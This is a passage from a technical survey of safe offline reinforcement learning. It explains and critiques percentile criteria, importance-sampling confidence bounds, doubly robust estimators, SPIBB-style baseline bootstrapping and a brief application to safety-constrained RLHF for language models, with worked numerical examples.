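V(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ Q_α[ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] }

where Q_α is the α-quantile over the posterior. The algorithm starts with V = 0. For every state-action pair, it calculates the sum in square brackets under each posterior draw, sorts the results and takes the quantile. It then picks the best action in each state and repeats the procedure with the new values. Each round reduces the distance to the solution by at least the factor γ, so the values converge.

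If α is δ/|S|, the computed values are lower bounds on the policy's true values in all states at once, with a posterior probability of at least 1 − δ. A computed value can be too high only if the true expected value of the next state is below its quantile in at least one state. The probability of this is at most δ/|S| for each state, and therefore at most δ over all states. The number of actions doesn't affect the bound, because a deterministic policy uses only one action in each state. With 25 states and δ = 0.05, α is 0.002, so the algorithm needs at least 500 draws to expect even one below the quantile.

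With enough data, the posterior is nearly Gaussian, which makes the gain easy to calculate. For 25 states and 4 actions, a credible region shaped to fit the posterior must extend about 7.3 standard deviations from the mean, while the quantile at α = 0.002 is only 2.9 standard deviations below it. At equal confidence levels, the ratio of these distances grows roughly with the square root of the number of states.

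The method still assumes that the errors are bad in every state at once. Suppose a policy visits 25 states equally often, and the errors in their next-state values are independent with standard deviation σ. These errors largely cancel in the return, because their average has a standard deviation of only σ/5. The 5% quantile of that average is 0.33σ below the mean, but the algorithm subtracts 2.9σ in every state, almost nine times as much. If the errors all move together, for example because every patient responds less well than the prior suggests, the exact quantile is 1.6σ below the mean and the method is much less overcautious. The paper lists ignoring such correlations as its main limitation.

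### Weighing the mean against the tail

Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, object to the percentile criterion itself, because it ignores both the mean return and the size of the losses beyond the quantile. Their soft-robust objective is a weighted average of the mean and the expected shortfall:

(1 − λ) · E[ ρ(π, M) ] + λ · (mean of ρ(π, M) over the worst fraction δ of the posterior)

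This is equivalent to a worst case over the weights of the posterior draws. With λ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, an adversary may multiply the weight of each draw by any factor from 0.5 to 10.5, as long as the weights still add up to 1.

At λ = 1 the objective is the expected shortfall, which is a valid floor at confidence 1 − δ. For smaller λ it isn't a floor, because a high mean can make up for a bad tail. A policy with a mean of 12 and an expected shortfall of 2 scores 7 at λ = 1/2, so it ranks above a baseline that is certain to earn 6.

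The soft-robust objective is also NP-hard to optimise. Lobo and colleagues use a mixed-integer program for small problems and a robust MDP for larger ones. They show that with λ = 0 and a correct prior, the predicted return of the selected policy is right on average, even though the algorithm selected it for having the highest prediction. Averaging the return over the posterior removes the optimizer's curse in this sense, but computing the return of the average model does not.

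### Tests of the posterior methods

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* compares the state-by-state quantile with several alternatives on a swimmer in a river (5 states), a shop's inventory (30 states) and pest control (50 states). The two versions of the pest problem differ in the number of posterior draws. For each method, the table gives the 5% quantile of the return over environments that the algorithm had not used for training:

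| Method | River | Inventory | Pests, small version | Pests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile at each state | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Weighted credible region | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Unweighted credible region | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 461 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Concentration inequality | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

The credible regions in the table use the sum of absolute differences. Weighting them recovered most of the loss in the inventory problem but little of it in the small pest problem. In the river problem, the results for the quantile method and the credible regions differ by less than the margin of error. Sets from the concentration inequality did worst in every problem, and in the inventory problem the policies they produced earned no more than ordering nothing.

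The soft-robust method, which the paper describes as maximising the mean, was slightly ahead in the inventory problem. When the target was the 30% quantile, it also beat the quantile method in the river problem and the larger pest problem. This is plausible because dividing δ among the states makes the quantile method cautious even when the user wants only moderate confidence.

The training and test environments came from the same posterior, so the results show how well each method optimises the quantile when the posterior is right, but not what happens when the prior is wrong.

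### From a floor to an improvement

The credible-region and quantile methods bound the absolute return, and the soft-robust objective also uses it. Of the methods above, only those of Petrik and colleagues compare the new policy with a baseline. A clinic that has a lower bound on the new policy's return still needs an upper bound on the baseline's return to show that the new policy is better.

If the baseline produced the log, the recorded episodes give this bound without a model. Suppose the log holds 1,000 independent episodes with returns between 0 and 20. By Hoeffding's inequality, regardless of the number of states, the probability that the baseline's true return exceeds the observed average by more than 0.86 is at most 2.5%. If the floor for the new policy also fails with a probability of at most 2.5%, the comparison is safe at δ = 0.05. Both probabilities must be of the same kind,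 so a Bayesian floor needs a posterior bound on the baseline's return, which the clinic can get by computing that return in each posterior draw.

With a posterior, it is better to compare the two policies' returns draw by draw. But this only helps with checking a policy, and a search for the highest worst-case return may already have discarded the right one. In the earlier example with a state worth either +10 or −10, where the optimal policy always earns 1 more than the baseline, suppose a third policy avoids that state and earns 0. It has the highest worst-case return, since the optimal policy can end up with −9, so a robust MDP selects it. It then fails the comparison with the baseline, because it earns 10 less if the uncertain state turns out well. The clinic keeps the baseline and misses a certain gain of 1.

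## How can a candidate policy be tested without a model of the environment?

Worst-case methods first estimate the environment, and most of their bounds loosen as the number of states grows. In high-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2015, the algorithm tests a single candidate policy directly on recorded episodes:

1. It puts one fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
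2. It uses the training set to search for a candidate policy.
3. It estimates the candidate's return from the test set and computes a lower confidence bound on it.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is at least the required level ρ₋, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found".

Any learning algorithm can supply the candidate, even a greedy one, because the test limits the chance that a bad candidate passes. But if the candidate fails, the user gains nothing from the log. The search that Thomas and colleagues recommend therefore predicts the bound each policy would get on the test set. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. "No Solution Found" means only that this candidate failed on this log, and a better policy may still exist.

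### Reweighting recorded episodes

The test set shows what happened under the baseline policy. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to the episodes that the candidate would produce more often. Under a policy π, an episode has the probability

p₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel when we divide the candidate's probability by the baseline's. The remaining ratio is the episode's weight:

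w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

The candidate's estimated return is the average of w · R over the test episodes, where R is the observed return rescaled to between 0 and 1.

For example, a clinic's baseline policy gives a high dose with probability 0.2, and the candidate gives one with probability 0.6. Each high dose multiplies an episode's weight by 3, and each low dose multiplies it by 0.5. Episodes with two high doses make up 4% of the two-step episodes in the log. Their weight of 9 raises this share to 36%, which is what it would be under the candidate.

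This calculation needs no model or posterior, and the number of states doesn't appear in it. The recorded state can omit things that affect the patient, as long as both policies choose actions using only what is recorded.

However, the clinic must know how likely the baseline was to choose each action. Software can log these probabilities, but doctors don't usually assign probabilities to treatments when choosing them, so the clinic would have to estimate them. If the estimates are 5% too low at each of 20 steps, the episode's weight is 2.8 times too high, and a bad policy may pass the test.

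The baseline must also sometimes take the actions that the candidate takes. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluating a policy requires such coverage only along that policy's own trajectories, so evaluation can succeed on logs too sparse for finding the best policy. If the baseline never takes one of the candidate's actions, the log contains no episodes with that action, and the estimate is too low on average because rescaled returns can't be negative. The lower bound therefore remains valid, as Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh show in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). But if the baseline always takes one action in the first state and the candidate always takes another, every weight is zero and the candidate can't pass.

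### Three ways to compute the lower bound

A few episodes can have enormous weights, which makes it hard to find a useful bound. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* illustrates this with Mountain Car, a standard test problem. In 100,000 episodes of up to 20 steps, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts a margin proportional to that largest possible value, gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 for a return that has to lie between 0 and 1. An inequality that also uses the sample variance gave −129,703.

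Thomas and colleagues solved this problem by replacing every weighted return above a threshold c with c. This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the new mean is also a lower bound on the original one. With Ȳ and s² as the mean and sample variance of the n truncated values, the bound is

Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2 s² ln(2/δ) / n )

The bound no longer contains the largest possible value. In the Mountain Car example, the best threshold was about 100, and the bound rose to 0.154. The algorithm chooses the threshold, c, from a separate 5% of the episodes, because the proof requires that c not depend on the data used to compute the bound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that if returns can be negative, the user has to shift them by a known minimum first.

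High-confidence policy improvement can also use two less cautious bounds. Student's t-test treats the average weighted return as normally distributed and, at δ = 0.05 with large n, subtracts 1.645 standard errors, compared with 2.7 for the last term alone in the formula above. The bootstrap resamples the weighted returns 2,000 times with replacement and takes a low quantile of the resampled averages after correcting for bias and skewness.

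Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm "safe" with the concentration inequality and "semi-safe" with the other two, which rely on assumptions that are reasonable but not strictly true. They compared the error rates on samples from a skewed distribution, with 100,000 trials for each sample size and δ = 0.05:

| Lower bound | Guarantee | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | Exact | 0 |
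| t-test | Approximate | Below 5% for small samples, approaching 5% |
| Bootstrap | Approximate | About 5% at every sample size |

This was a mild test because the largest of 2,000 draws from that distribution is typically about five times the mean, whereas the largest weighted return in the Mountain Car data was about 1,650 times the mean. Small samples usually miss such rare large values, so the estimate is usually too low and the lower bound tends to be conservative, though this is not guaranteed.

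When the baseline produced the log, the clinic can also bound the candidate's improvement directly instead of comparing its return with a fixed level ρ₋, which might be set below the baseline's true return. The average of (w − 1) · R is an unbiased estimate of the improvement, the candidate's return minus the baseline's. Each (w − 1) · R is at least −1, so the truncated bound applies after adding 1 to each.

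### Why the test data must be separate

An algorithm that searches and tests on the same episodes may accept a bad policy that looks good on them by chance, as can also happen with draws from the posterior. The split avoids this because the algorithm chooses its one candidate before it uses the test set.

Without a split, the algorithm could divide δ among the candidates. For 1,000 policies listed in advance, each test would have to run at δ = 0.00005. Under a normal approximation, this increases the margin from 1.645 to 3.89 standard errors. Getting the original margin back would take 5.6 times as many episodes, whereas the split gives up only a fifth of the log.

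Users can undo this protection by accident if they get "No Solution Found", change a setting and run the algorithm again with the same test set. If they learn only that each candidate failed, and stop at the first that passes, the probability of accepting a bad candidate within k attempts is at most kδ. If they also see the estimates and use them to adjust the next candidate, this limit may not hold. To keep the total probability of accepting a bad candidate to at most δ, they can collect a new test set for each attempt and run the tests at δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on.

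For a version of the algorithm that updates the policy repeatedly, the 2015 paper incorrectly bounds the probability of at least one failure in k rounds by 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrects the bound to kδ. He adds that this bound may not be tight, but that because the rounds share training data, nobody had shown whether the smaller bound for independent tests applies.

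### Results on three test problems

Thomas and colleagues ran the batch algorithm 100 times on Mountain Car for each log size, with δ = 0.05. With 50 episodes, the version using the concentration inequality never accepted a new policy. It produced improvements with 900 episodes, or with 400 when it used a more careful search. That search considers only mixtures of a new policy with the initial one and uses cross-validation to choose the proportions. The t-test version needed less data, and the bootstrap version needed the least. With 5,000 episodes, all three versions found an optimal policy.

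They also tested a version that collects new episodes with each policy it accepts, using a 4 × 4 grid, Mountain Car and a digital marketing task. In the marketing task, which was based on data from a large company, the policy chooses advertisements for website visitors. With the bootstrap, this version could guarantee improvements after as few as 50 episodes. It never accepted a bad policy in the grid or marketing problems, and its error rate in Mountain Car was below 0.6%, compared with the permitted 5%.

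These error rates don't confirm the exact guarantee. To save data, the version in the experiments kept its old test episodes after changing the policy, so later candidates depended slightly on the data used to test them. With the concentration inequality, its guarantee is exact only until the first policy change. The marketing result comes from only 10 runs. A test can also make this error only when the candidate is bad, so a search that mostly finds good candidates will have a low error rate even with a weak test.

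### Why long episodes are a problem

An episode's weight is the product of one factor per step. If the candidate is 1.5 times as likely as the baseline to take the recorded action at each of 20 steps, the weight is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions by a fair coin toss, while the candidate takes the first with probability 0.75. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.5 or 0.5. To isolate the effect of the weights, let every episode have a return of exactly 1. The standard error of the estimate from 10,000 episodes would be:

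| Steps | Largest weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 638 million | 2.6 |

At 50 steps, the standard error is larger than the range of possible returns. Even at 20 steps, 62% of the expected weight falls on the 2% of logged episodes in which the baseline took the first action at least 15 times, so the estimate depends heavily on few episodes.

In general, the amount of data needed can grow like C^H, where H is the number of steps and C is the largest ratio of the candidate's action probability to the baseline's. Jiang and Xie conclude that importance sampling is practical only for policies very close to the one that produced the log. Mixing the candidate with the baseline brings it closer, but can give up most of the change in behaviour. If the clinic uses the candidate's choice at only a fifth of the steps, picked at random, the factors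 become 1.1 and 0.9, and the largest 20-step weight drops from 3,325 to 6.7.

Other estimators reduce the variance. The per-step version multiplies each reward by only the ratios up to its own step, because later actions can't affect it. This helps with early rewards but not with an outcome known only at the end of treatment.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, which keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns but makes it biased. Brunskill notes that with a single episode, the estimate's expected value is the baseline's return, whatever the candidate is. Thomas and colleagues therefore use weighted importance sampling to search for candidates but not in the safety test.

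Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, combine importance sampling with a model. Their estimator works backwards from the end of the episode:

Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ [ rₜ + γ Vₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here wₜ is the ratio for one step, and V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions of the candidate's return from a state and from a state-action pair. The weights multiply only the difference between what happened and what the model predicted. A bad model increases the variance but adds no bias, as long as it is fitted to separate data. In the example where every return is 1, a correct model would remove the error.

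The doubly robust estimator can't remove the randomness of the outcomes. If a fair coin toss decided whether each 20-step episode ended in recovery or failure, the standard error from 10,000 episodes would still be 0.047 with perfect predictions, compared with 0.005 if the candidate policy had generated the data. Jiang and Li prove that no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance unless it assumes more about the environment, for instance that the earlier history doesn't matter once the recorded state is known.

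Another experiment used the estimator for safe policy improvement in Mountain Car, with 100-step episodes. With the new estimator, the algorithm accepted policies further from the baseline and achieved much larger gains than with importance sampling. The experiment was repeated with candidates trained to do as badly as possible, to check that the result wasn't just luck with good candidates. In that test, with 5,000 episodes, the new estimator was at least as safe as importance sampling. But the algorithm picked the best of 40 combinations of data split and mixing rate, using a normal approximation and no correction for the number of tests, so the experiment doesn't support an exact guarantee.

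According to *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019), an estimator can avoid the product of ratios, and the exponential growth in variance, by comparing how often the two policies visit each state. But the recorded state must then contain everything relevant, and the algorithm has to estimate the visit frequencies from the log, so errors in those estimates can bias the result.

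### Tests for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same procedure to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to write responses that score highly under a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, adds a cost model trained on people's judgements of which responses are more harmful, and requires the average cost to stay below a limit with probability at least 1 − δ.

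HC-RLHF first trains a candidate under a stricter cost limit than the test uses, so that the candidate is likely to pass. The candidate then answers held-out prompts, and a t-test gives an upper bound on its average cost. If the bound is too high, the algorithm reports that it found no solution. The test needs no importance weights, because the candidate can generate responses without anyone acting on them. But the cost model scores these responses, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm that the model scores too low. It also assumes that users will write prompts like those in the test.

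In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model, which rules out a failure rate above 9.5% at 95% confidence. However, every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would have rejected an unsafe one. In a separate comparison, with a single run at each of five cost limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while an earlier method without a safety test missed the two strictest.

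The t-test is also less reliable here than for weighted returns, because missing a rare large cost makes an upper bound too low. If one response in 4,000 has a cost of 20 and all others have a cost of −0.004, the average is about +0.001, so the model is unsafe at a limit of 0. A test on 4,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing the high-cost response, in which case the model passes. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues offer as an alternative, would reject this model, but at δ = 0.1 it would also reject any model whose measured average cost was above −0.34.

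*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling for companies that use a language model without access to its response probabilities. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N responses and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. If N is too large, the program may pick responses that score highly because of its errors. On a set of school maths problems, the scores kept rising with N, but accuracy could peak and then fall.

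The company has a log with one response per prompt and a measure of how good each was. To estimate what a larger N would achieve, it needs the weight of each logged response. If a response scores higher than a share F of the model's responses to the same prompt, and there are no ties, its weight is

w = N · F^(N−1)

The company can estimate F by sampling more responses, so it doesn't need their probabilities. At N = 8, the best possible response has a weight of 8 and a median one 0.06. No weight can exceed N, however long the response is, because the formula treats the whole response as one action.

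The algorithm computes lower bounds on the improvement over N = 1 that hold for all candidate values of N at once, so it can compare them on the same data. It picks the N with the highest bound, or stays with N = 1 if no bound is positive. In Schweisthal and colleagues' comparison for one of the models, this rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the N with the highest estimated value. The guarantee holds only in the limit of a large log, and larger values of N need more data. In a synthetic test at N = 256, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 88.7% of the time with importance sampling alone and 94% of the time with a doubly robust version.

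## How does keeping to the baseline where data are scarce make the problem solvable?

SPIBB (Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping), the method of Laroche and colleagues, lets the new policy differ from the baseline policy only where the log contains enough data. This limits the search in advance so that every policy the method can return comes with a guarantee, whereas a test on held-out episodes can only accept or reject a finished candidate. "Bootstrapping" here means relying on the baseline, not the resampling technique used for confidence bounds.

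Laroche and colleagues begin by rewriting the safety criterion without a posterior:

maximise ρ(π, M̂)

subject to ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ for every M in Ξ

The objective is now the return in the estimated model, which an ordinary planning algorithm can compute. Because the ambiguity set Ξ contains the true environment with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that meets the constraint loses more than ζ with probability at most δ.

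*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) points out that this problem is still intractable. Its constraint requires the same NP-hard worst-case comparison as robust baseline regret. SPIBB searches a smaller set of policies in which safety can be proved, so it does not solve the original problem and may miss the best solution, which can lie outside that set.

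Approximate regret minimisation, the earlier method of Petrik and colleagues, also favours the baseline, but it does so by treating the baseline's transitions as known. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline takes each action some of the time, this assumption removes all uncertainty, and the method returns the best policy in the estimated model.

### One state worked through

The user chooses a count threshold N∧. If a state-action pair has fewer than N∧ observations, SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability for that action. In each state, it then gives all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest estimated value. This basic version is called Π_b-SPIBB. A variant, Π_≤b-SPIBB, may also lower the probability of a poorly observed action below the baseline's value, but never raise it above that value.

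Here is a state with four actions and N∧ = 20. The last three columns give the probabilities that each method assigns:

| Action | Baseline policy | Observations | Estimated value | Greedy | Π_b-SPIBB | Π_≤b-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 200 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 80 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

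The counts only serve to show the arithmetic. In 287 visits, this baseline would normally take actions 3 and 4 more often.

The greedy learner switches entirely to action 4 because of a single good result. Π_b-SPIBB leaves actions 3 and 4 at 0.15 and 0.05. The other two actions share a probability of 0.8, and all of it goes to action 2. The estimated gain over the baseline is

0.8 · 1.2 − (0.5 · 1.0 + 0.3 · 1.2) = 0.10

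Actions 3 and 4 don't appear in this calculation because both policies take them equally often. If the true value of action 4 were −3 instead of 2, the greedy learner would get −3 in this state, while Π_b-SPIBB would still be 0.10 better than the baseline.

The same cancellation appears in a general formula for the difference between two policies in one environment:

ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ [π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)] Q_b(s, a)

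Here d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s under the new policy, and Q_b(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the baseline. Where the new policy copies the baseline, the term in square brackets is zero, so an error in Q_b has no effect.

After adjusting the policy in every state, SPIBB recalculates the new policy's values in the estimated model and repeats the procedure. Laroche and colleagues prove that this converges to the policy with the highest return in M̂ among those that copy the baseline on uncertain pairs. Each adjustment takes time proportional to the number of actions, so the calculation takes about as long as ordinary planning.

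The threshold determines how far the result can move from the baseline. With N∧ = 1, all four actions count as well observed and Π_b-SPIBB becomes the greedy learner. With N∧ = 5, only action 4 is uncertain, and action 2 receives probability 0.95. With N∧ = 100, only action 1 is well observed. It keeps its probability of 0.5 because there is no other well-observed action to exchange probability with, so the policy in this state does not change.

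### Why the variant loses its proof

Π_≤b-SPIBB also removes action 3, which has the lowest estimated value of the four, 0.4. Moving its probability of 0.15 to action 2 adds an estimated 0.12 to the gain. But that figure depends on the value of action 3, which is estimated from only six observations in the log.

Suppose action 3 is worth 0.4 to 19 patients in 20 and 52.4 to the remaining one. Its true value is then 3.0. The chance that none of six patients belongs to the group that benefits is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, and in that case the estimate is exactly 0.4. Removing action 3 then lowers the policy's value by 0.15 · (3.0 − 1.2) = 0.27. The other actions raise it by only 0.10, so the new policy is worse than the baseline by 0.17.

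The variant thus protects against overestimates of uncertain actions but not against underestimates. It also removes the actions with the lowest estimates, which are more likely to be low by chance. Laroche and colleagues state that its calculation still converges but that the safety guarantee no longer holds.

In their experiments, the variant was nevertheless often safer than Π_b-SPIBB. They attribute this to the baseline, which tends to take better-than-average actions. An action it rarely takes is therefore probably a poor one, and removing it usually helps. When a random policy produced the log instead, the variant lost this advantage and Π_b-SPIBB did slightly better.

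### The safety theorem

Let π be the policy that Π_b-SPIBB returns, M* the true environment and V_max a bound on the absolute value of the return. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true loss relative to the baseline is at most

ζ = (4 V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

In the main text of the paper, the logarithm is misprinted outside the square root. The appendix has it inside, which matches the result of solving the concentration inequality for the error. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 25.6 and its square root about 5.1, so the misprint makes the first term about five times too large.

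The first term is a penalty for errors in the model, and it depends on N∧, which the user chooses, rather than on the smallest count in the log. Petrik and colleagues had proved a similar bound for the best policy in the estimated model, but it needs enough data on every state-action pair. In all the experiments of Laroche and colleagues, at least one pair had so little data that this older bound was trivial. SPIBB avoids this problem by keeping to the baseline at such pairs. However, when N∧ is 10 or 20, as is common in experiments, SPIBB's own penalty is larger than the whole range of possible returns.

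The term in square brackets lowers ζ by the new policy's improvement over the baseline in the estimated model. Suppose the penalty is 0.8 and the estimated returns are 10 for the baseline and 10.5 for the new policy. The guaranteed ζ is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the new policy's estimated return were 11, ζ would be −0.2, so the new policy would be better than the baseline by at least 0.2 with probability 1 − δ.

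The credit can't be negative, because SPIBB returns the policy with the highest estimated return in a set that includes the baseline. The penalty alone is therefore a valid ζ before training, and Scholl and colleagues state the theorem in this form.

The penalty covers every policy in the set, so the optimizer's curse doesn't invalidate the credit, even though the algorithm also used this log to choose the policy.

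### How the proof deals with uncertain actions

The new policy still takes uncertain actions, so the proof has to show that poor estimates of their effects don't matter much. Laroche and colleagues do this by treating these actions as part of the environment.

In the four-action state, every policy that SPIBB considers takes action 3 or 4 in 20% of visits, exactly as the baseline does. It has a free choice only in the other 80%. The proof therefore merges everything that happens between one free choice and the next into a single long step. A long step begins with a well-observed action and then follows the baseline's uncertain actions, if any come up, until the policy is free to choose again. The argument then has four parts:

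1. Every policy in SPIBB's set corresponds to a policy that chooses among long steps, and the two have the same return.
2. The log contains at least N∧ examples of each long step, because each begins with a well-observed action. The uncertain actions within them occur at the right rates because the baseline produced the log.
3. By the concentration inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated outcomes of all long steps are within ε = √((2/N∧) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) of the true ones. This changes the return of any policy in the set by at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ).
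4. The comparison involves two returns, the new policy's and the baseline's, which doubles the error to 4εV_max/(1 − γ).

Laroche and colleagues suspect that half this penalty would be enough but have not proved it.

Merging steps also explains why a well-observed action may safely lead to states with little data. Suppose 200 patients receive a drug and then spread over 50 different states, four to each. If all actions in those states are uncertain, the new policy follows the baseline there, so the log contains 200 examples of what happens next. R-MIN, which Scholl and colleagues include in their comparison, instead lowers the value of every rarely observed pair to the minimum possible in any environment. The drug would look disastrous under R-MIN, even if all 200 patients had recovered.

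One step of the proof is not quite complete because it treats two estimates as identical when they can differ. SPIBB calculates the outcomes of long steps from the estimated model, while the concentration inequality applies to long steps counted directly in the log. For example, if the baseline takes an uncertain action with probability 0.05 and the log shows it in 4 of 100 visits, SPIBB's calculation uses 0.05 and the direct count uses 0.04. The difference is probably small in most cases.

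### A budget instead of a threshold

A fixed threshold wastes information. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 patients recovered on the standard treatment and all 19 patients recovered on an alternative. If the alternative were no better, the chance of 19 recoveries would be 10⁻¹⁹. Even the cautious formula for the size of Ξ puts the alternative's true recovery rate at 63% or more, so the rewritten safety criterion would allow the clinic to switch. SPIBB with N∧ = 20 would leave the alternative's share of patients unchanged until the data included a 20th patient treated with it, and could then give it to everyone.

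Soft-SPIBB, by Nadjahi and colleagues, replaces the threshold with a budget. The new policy may change any probability, but in every state s it must satisfy

Σₐ e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ β

where β is the budget and e(s, a) measures the uncertainty of the pair. One choice for it is

e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · ln( 2 |S| |A| / δ ) )

Changing the policy at a state-action pair with one observation uses ten times as much of the budget as the same change at a pair with 100. Π_b-SPIBB is a special case, in which a change at a pair below the observation threshold would use an infinite amount of the budget, while changes at pairs above it use so little that the budget never runs out.

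In the four-action state, the error is proportional to 1/√N, and the common factor only rescales the budget. With a budget of 0.1 in these units, the best permitted policy is:

| Action | Baseline policy | Error (1/√N) | Estimated value | Soft-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.05 |

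Moving probability from action 3 to action 2 gives the largest estimated gain per unit of budget. This uses 0.078 of the budget, and the rest allows a partial move from action 1 to action 2. Action 4 stays at 0.05 because raising its probability would use too much of the budget for the estimated gain. If its single trial had given an estimated value of 3.0, Soft-SPIBB would have raised its probability to 0.14, Π_b-SPIBB would still have left it at 0.05, and a greedy learner would have taken the action every time.

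Nadjahi and colleagues give two ways to compute the policy. The exact version solves a linear program in every state. The approximate version is much faster. It repeatedly takes probability from the action with the lowest estimated value and gives it to the action with the largest improvement per unit of error, until the error budget runs out.

### The errors in Soft-SPIBB's guarantee

Nadjahi and colleagues support their safety claim with two theorems. One of them assumes that uncertainty grows only slowly along a path. If a patient is in state s and receives action a, the average error at the next state-action pair under the baseline must satisfy

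Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s′ | s, a) π_b(a′ | s′) e(s′, a′) ≤ κ e(s, a), with κ < 1/γ

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, show that very simple environments violate this assumption. Suppose 100 patients receive the only available treatment and half move to each of two final states. Each final state has 50 observations, so the error there is √2 (about 1.41) times as large as before. At γ = 0.95, the assumption permits a factor of less than 1.05. An uneven split in the log makes the average error even larger. Two equally likely successors violate the assumption whenever γ exceeds 0.707, and with more successors it also fails at lower values. In randomly generated environments, the researchers found no baseline and log that satisfied the assumption for any γ above 0.6.

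The other theorem avoids this assumption but requires the new policy to be "advantageous", meaning that in every state its choice of action must be at least as good on average as the baseline's, if the baseline takes over afterwards. Soft-SPIBB meets this condition in the estimated model if it stops after one round of improvement. In later rounds, it estimates the value of actions assuming that the new policy, not the baseline, takes over afterwards, so the condition can fail.

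The proof of this theorem also wrongly applies Hoeffding's inequality to values calculated from the estimated model. The inequality holds for averages of independent observations, but a value from the estimated model chains together transitions from different episodes and isn't such an average.

The corrected algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, replaces these values in the safety condition with plain averages. For each state-action pair, it averages the returns that followed in the log, and calls the result Q̂(s, a). It keeps the budget and adds the constraint

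Σₐ π(a | s) Q̂(s, a) ≥ Σₐ π_b(a | s) Q̂(s, a) for every state s

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy then loses at most βG_max/(1 − γ), where G_max bounds the absolute value of the return in a single episode. The proof by Scholl and colleagues uses the formula for the difference in performance between two policies and splits Q_b into the estimate Q̂ and its error. The Q̂ term can't be negative because of the new constraint. The budget limits the error term to at most βG_max per visit, and the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ).

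The theorem assumes that the returns being averaged are independent. If the same patient passes through a state twice, the two returns share their later rewards, so they are not independent. Using only the first visit in each episode would avoid this.

Scholl and colleagues also propose an error function that accounts for the variance of the returns. Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs, δ is 0.05 and the standard deviation of the returns is 5% of their possible range. With 10,000 observations of a pair, the new error is about a fifth of the old one (0.008 instead of 0.041). With only 100 observations, it is slightly larger (0.47 instead of 0.41), because estimating the variance also takes data.

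Another variant, Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, counts only increases in probability against the budget. Like Π_≤b-SPIBB, it has no proven guarantee, but it performed best among the SPIBB methods in the researchers' tests.

### Changing only the busiest states

Decision Points RL, by Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, changes fewer states but can change them completely. It approves an action a in state s if

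N(s, a) ≥ N∧ and Q̂(s, a) ≥ V̂(s)

where V̂(s) is the average return that the log shows after visits to s, whatever the baseline did there. A state with at least one approved action is a decision point. In all other states, the algorithm outputs "DEFER" and the baseline decides as before. If the baseline is a doctor, this means that the doctor simply carries on, and the algorithm needs no formula for the doctor's behaviour. In a test on intensive-care records, it deferred more than 95% of the time.

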